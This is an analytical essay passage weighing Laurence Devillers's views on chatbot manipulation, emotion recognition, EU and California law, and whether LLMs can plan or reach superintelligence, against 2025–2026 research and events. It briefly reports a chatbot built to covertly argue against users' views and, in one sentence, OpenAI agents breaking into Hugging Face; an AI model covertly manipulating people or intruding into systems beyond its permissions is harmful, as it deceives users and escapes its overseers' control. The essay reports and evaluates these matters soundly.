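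Adults behaved differently in *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans* (2024), for which Natalia Kalashnikova, Ioana Vasilescu and Devillers recorded 16 hours of conversation about ecological habits. A Pepper robot, a Google Home speaker or another person tried to nudge each participant's opinions. Participants changed their minds on more questions with a human than with a device. Devillers's data therefore support special protection for children more than a general claim that machines manipulate people better than other people do, at least for the scripted machines of that time.

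Current language models are far more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was better than debate champions at changing people's minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results strongly support her view that a machine without feelings can move people.

But she worries most about influence that people don't notice, for which the evidence is weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points.

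One point can matter, since smaller margins can decide elections. The experiment also concerned an economic policy, which few people are emotional about, and it was not designed to study lonely people who had come to love the chatbot. Still, it suggests that visible arguments are more dangerous than hidden hints. This is awkward for regulators, because open argument is also how people legitimately change each other's minds.

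Devillers's other example was propaganda. She told DirectIndustry that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, had put 300 questions about Ukraine to several chatbots, and that ChatGPT produced three times as much manipulative material from Russian networks as the others. The institute published such a study in October 2025, using neutral, slanted and malicious questions in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources tied to the Russian state, and ChatGPT cited the most. However, the threefold difference appears to be between ChatGPT's answers to malicious and neutral questions, not between ChatGPT and the other chatbots. The researchers also counted sources and did not measure whether anyone believed them.

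### Machines that listen for feelings

A smart speaker that labels its owner's voice as sad or angry can store the label with the time and the subject of the conversation. After a few months, its maker has a record of what upsets this person and when they are likely to give in. An employer can build the same kind of record on its staff.

At least one bank has already tried something like this. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €670,000, for using software to estimate customers' emotional state from recorded calls. The bank used the results to decide whom to call back first, and had not properly told customers about the analysis.

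Mistakes in emotion detection, which Devillers has always admitted, make such monitoring worse. If the software is right 90% of the time and an employee is really angry in 50 of 1,000 calls, it will correctly flag 45 of those calls. It will also flag 95 of the 950 calm ones, so about two thirds of its flags will be wrong.

Her own position contains a tension. She complained to DirectIndustry that a chatbot can't tell when its user is desperate, and mentioned her work on adding sound and gesture so that machines grasp the context better. But a system that detects despair in order to help also records it, so the user's protection depends on a rule about who may keep the data and for what purpose.

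### Law, standards and school

Sorbonne University quotes Devillers as saying that she aims to lay the groundwork for good practice, not to regulate. In the Futuribles article she and Courtier-Orgogozo already called law, standards and ethics indispensable, and by November 2025 she complained that European law was too weak. She said the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, put chatbots such as ChatGPT in the "moderate risk" category, and that its only measure against manipulation was to tell companies to avoid subliminal manipulation.

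That understates what the Act covers. Since February 2025 it has prohibited purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Her complaint that the Act isn't precise enough is fairer. The ban on manipulation applies only if the system materially distorts somebody's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, which is very hard to prove when an attachment grew over a year of pleasant conversations.

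She cited California as the better example. She said that from July 2026, a law passed there on 13 October 2025 would require companion chatbots to prevent emotional dependence. The governor signed a law on companion chatbots that day, but it took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires less than she said. Companies must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a user might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who talk of suicide. They must also remind minors every three hours to take a break. The law contains no general duty to prevent dependence, and it omits an earlier draft's limits on reward techniques that keep users hooked.

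Telling people that they are talking to a machine may not help much. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy. Those who knew an AI had written it were just as persuaded as the others. A French commission goes further in its report of 10 November 2026, presented in CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*. It names emotional dependence among the risks of generative AI and recommends removing all "affective bias" from the algorithms. Devillers has wanted something close to this for years, though many users evidently like warm chatbots.

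She sounded discouraged about standards. She had once hoped that companies and users would choose tools with the help of an ethics index, but admitted to DirectIndustry that this hadn't happened. She said few manufacturers take an interest in standards, even though they need them to certify that their products comply with the law. She also criticised developers for testing AI agents mostly on well-known benchmarks instead of in real interaction with people. This is a serious gap where dependence is concerned, because a short test won't detect an attachment that takes months to form.

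Education is the remedy Devillers returns to most. Courtier-Orgogozo and Devillers reject the idea that AI is too complicated for ordinary citizens, and want schoolchildren to try the tools and question them. Devillers gave such a lesson herself in December 2023, which was broadcast to several lycées and recorded in *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (Devillers, 2023). Two years later she described French provision as a "cosmic void" and asked for proper teacher training in place of online courses. Lessons can teach pupils to check a chatbot's sources, but they may do less to prevent attachment, since Weizenbaum's secretary became attached to ELIZA even though she knew what it was.

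The Futuribles article also proposes an equivalent for AI of the IPCC, the international panel that reviews climate science. It describes this body as a tool for worldwide regulation and cooperation, although the IPCC assesses research and leaves regulation to governments. In January 2025, about a hundred experts backed by some thirty countries published a similar assessment for AI, the first *International AI Safety Report*. It covers the manipulation of public opinion as well as loss of control, and its chairman is Yoshua Bengio, whom Courtier-Orgogozo and Devillers had named as a supporter of the pause.

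## Her claim that superintelligence is marketing, tested against 2025 and 2026

Devillers made her most definite predictions about the technology itself in the DirectIndustry interview where she complained about manipulative chatbots and weak European law. She gave the interview in mid-November 2025, and her prediction that AI would stall turned out to be badly timed.

### What she predicted

Devillers first said that LLMs were "reaching saturation" and would not get much further at representing humans, who live among countless unplanned events that a "disembodied" machine can hardly grasp. Read literally, this is about modelling people, which is her own field, but when the interviewer asked about superintelligence, she extended it to LLMs in general. She said that tools that process little besides text have no understanding of the world, so they won't go very far. She predicted that they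 would be unable to produce an action plan and would "remain reactive". In her view, talk of superintelligence is marketing by companies that have invested too much to turn back. She expected the "LLM bubble" to burst, and thought some people would then look like charlatans.

She expected machines that plan to come from new methods, and denied only that LLMs would become them. She mentioned neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, but was most hopeful about JEPA, a design by Yann LeCun. Such a system, she thought, might chain abstract concepts into actions and build something structured, "even intentional", and tomorrow's power would come from this approach. This is quite a concession from someone who had long told audiences that machines lack intentions because they lack a living body.

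### How JEPA works

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, proposed JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) in 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. An LLM learns by guessing the next piece of text. Doing the same with video would mean guessing every pixel of the next frame, and most of that detail is unpredictable and useless, such as the exact flutter of leaves on a tree.

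A JEPA predicts a summary instead. An encoder network turns what the camera sees now into a list of numbers, a second encoder does the same for what comes next, and a third network, the predictor, predicts the second list from the first. Training reduces the distance between the predicted list and the real one, so the system can ignore the leaves and keep track of the car coming down the road. If the encoders gave everything the same summary, every prediction would be correct but useless. One way to prevent this is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first.

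Devillers said that an LLM predicts the next word, whereas JEPA would predict the next action. More accurately, JEPA predicts the next situation, and a planner uses those predictions to choose an action. Mido Assran and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built such a system in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, from which it learned what an arm movement changes. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts where many sequences of movements would lead. It carries out the first step of the sequence predicted to end closest to the goal, then starts again. In laboratories the model had never seen, robot arms picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts.

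This is real planning, though it covers only a few seconds of arm movement. Devillers had good reason to find it promising, but it doesn't show that LLMs can't learn to plan in another way.

### Saturation

Within weeks of the interview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about LLMs, wrote in January that the two felt like an inflection point, when many much harder coding problems became solvable. That was one developer's impression, but METR, an independent evaluator, was measuring something similar. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was a little over two hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and nearly five hours for Opus 4.5.

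A year later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure. Tests saturate once a model passes nearly everything in them. After that, scores can't rise much further however good the next model is, which from outside can look like a plateau in the models.

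OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, gives figures on how the company's staff use agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main ones. In October, agents finished without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

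OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed the kinds of work they give to agents, which could greatly affect the overall success rate. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and the share of monitoring grew from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. A change in the work could also have lowered the rate, since OpenAI had said in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex work.

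In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) says the agents failed 75% of the complex coding tasks. That is a little harsh, because the 75% includes tasks that an agent finished with some help from a researcher.

These figures alone could not refute Devillers, but together with METR's findings and the 2026 results in mathematics, they make it very hard to argue that LLMs had little room left to improve in November 2025.

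### Can an LLM make a plan?

An LLM on its own continues the text it is given, and in that sense Devillers is right to call it reactive. An AI agent puts the same model in a loop. The model receives a goal, writes a plan and calls a tool, such as a program that runs code. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then chooses its next step and may replace its plan. Developers also train models on long problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers.

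Devillers could reply that this is already a new method, and she would be partly right, since text prediction alone did not produce these agents. But they still have an LLM at their core and are not based on JEPA. She also mentioned in the same interview that ChatGPT-5 had come out "with multiple agents", so she knew about them when she made her prediction.

Mathematics provided the most demanding test. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread.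 The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Alpöge also released millions of lines of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Work on this scale needs a plan, because somebody has to divide the problem, remember which parts are finished and notice when an approach has failed. It is hard to say how much of this Claude did on the Riemann hypothesis, because a professional mathematician was working with it. The Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence of planning by machines, although credit for it is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents still turned a method into a complete proof in under four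 days. The claim that LLMs cannot produce an action plan is wrong.

Her narrower claim about representing humans holds up better. Lean checks immediately whether a step is valid, so an agent can fail thousands of times and lose only computing power. A chatbot has no comparable way to check whether it has understood a lonely person.

Today's agents are also still "reactive" in a stronger sense, because they mostly get their goals from people, even though they order their actions well. *IA, quo vadis ?* (Andler and Khamassi, 2025) argues that general AI requires some autonomy to find new problems as well as solve given ones. It defines autonomy as the ability to set one's own goals and actions and to order them so as to reach those goals. In September, OpenAI said in its first *Research acceleration* report that its systems could now do the work of a research intern, including well-defined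 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system.

That division of labour is only moderately comforting. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so agents that get their goals from people can still do things the public has good reason to fear.

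### A model of the world, and a mind

It is harder to test whether LLMs have a model of the world, because researchers disagree about what would count as one. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network of the same general type as an LLM only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could still read the positions of the pieces on the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

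*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, reports a less favorable result for a network trained on New York taxi journeys. The network gave nearly perfect directions, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%. So a network that only predicts sequences can form a model of its subject, but that model can be wrong in ways that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Devillers's phrase "no understanding of the world" is too strong, but her worry about how machines handle unplanned events is reasonable.

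LeCun has not changed his position. In November 2026 Musk announced the singularity, and Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, said AI might soon automate much of science, including AI research. LeCun answered that current systems still can't do physical and practical things that a child learns naturally, and that general intelligence will require world models that learn to anticipate the consequences of actions. The Decoder reported in 2026 that a growing number of researchers also regard the LLM approach as a dead end. LeCun's objection is strong against Musk's claim, because a system that is clumsy at physical tasks does not outperform people at almost everything. It is weaker against Wang's, because I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that is good at AI research, and most of that research happens on computers.

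Devillers also told DirectIndustry that LLMs can do "extraordinary things" and yet are "not intelligent at all". This makes sense in light of Andler and Khamassi's distinction between two ambitions in AI. One is a synthetic intelligence, made of the same stuff as ours and therefore with consciousness, understanding and emotion. The other is a substitute that does the same job, may work quite differently and may surpass the original, as chess programs do. Devillers denies that LLMs are intelligent in the first sense, and no theorem can show that she is wrong. Claude may have felt nothing while it worked on the Riemann hypothesis. But people normally define superintelligence by performance, so a substitute would qualify.

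### Is it marketing?

Companies do use this language to sell. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI had entered the "singularity", according to an article on the French site Developpez.com, *Pour Sam Altman, l'intelligence artificielle est entrée dans la « singularité »*. Two months later, however, OpenAI wrote that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

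Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works in Paris, takes the commercial explanation further than Devillers does. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that the companies' calls to slow down are "theater". He suggested that saving humanity is a convenient excuse for companies with public shareholders, which must explain every quarter why they missed their targets. He doubts that a personal assistant that manages your shopping can justify the sums OpenAI is spending. He expects many businesses to switch to Chinese models that they can download and run themselves, which could ruin OpenAI and Anthropic. This would burst Devillers's bubble, but for a different reason: good LLMs would have become cheap and easy to replace.

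Jordan is less convincing on the technology. In his summary, Geoffrey Hinton argues that we know how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then make many copies and combine what they learn, which leads to exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan said none of these steps was credible, but the copying step is already routine. In a large training run, many copies of a network work on different data and pool the resulting changes. Jordan's doubt that pooling leads to exponential growth is fair. He blamed the Hugging Face break-in mainly on bad engineering. He may be right, but bad engineering is also a likely way for people to lose control of a more capable system.

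If talk of superintelligence were only marketing, we would expect the companies' forecasts to be too optimistic. In *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), OpenAI said that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. The Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, so the forecast was too cautious, though it is only one forecast.

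A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, but OpenAI gave up nothing by making that call. Anthropic went further. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to hold back its best product. The delay in training is weaker evidence, and Jordan could call it theatre too, because forecasters at the AI Futures Project (December 2026)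 estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Employees may have a financial motive for voicing such fears, since they own shares and the fears advertise how powerful the models are. But some of them want training to stop, which is unlikely to raise the value of their shares. OpenAI's researchers also seem to believe in the tools. In a survey described by EconoTimes, the median researcher would rather lose 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, than lose the best coding agents, though the choice was hypothetical and the researchers didn't have to give anything up.

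Most likely, the companies profit from talk of superintelligence and many of their employees also believe it. Devillers makes a good case that the companies profit. But LeCun, whose alternative she recommends, has since founded a company to build world models, so sceptics can have a commercial interest too.

### December 2026

Devillers returned to these questions on 4 December 2026 in *Longue Vue*, a programme on Public Sénat. Jourdin took the headline from her warning that without safeguards we are heading for "risques majeurs" (major risks). In his introduction, he asks whether AI can escape its creators, whether machines will be more intelligent than humans and who will hold power in a world that AI dominates.

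The headline is weak evidence that Devillers had changed her mind since 2018, when she called talk of robots ruling humans "Frankenstein". The channel posed the questions and described AI as a technology whose development is accelerating. She did not specify a risk in her own warning. She could have meant loss of control, but mass manipulation and emotional dependence would also count as major risks, and she had been asking for safeguards against those for years.
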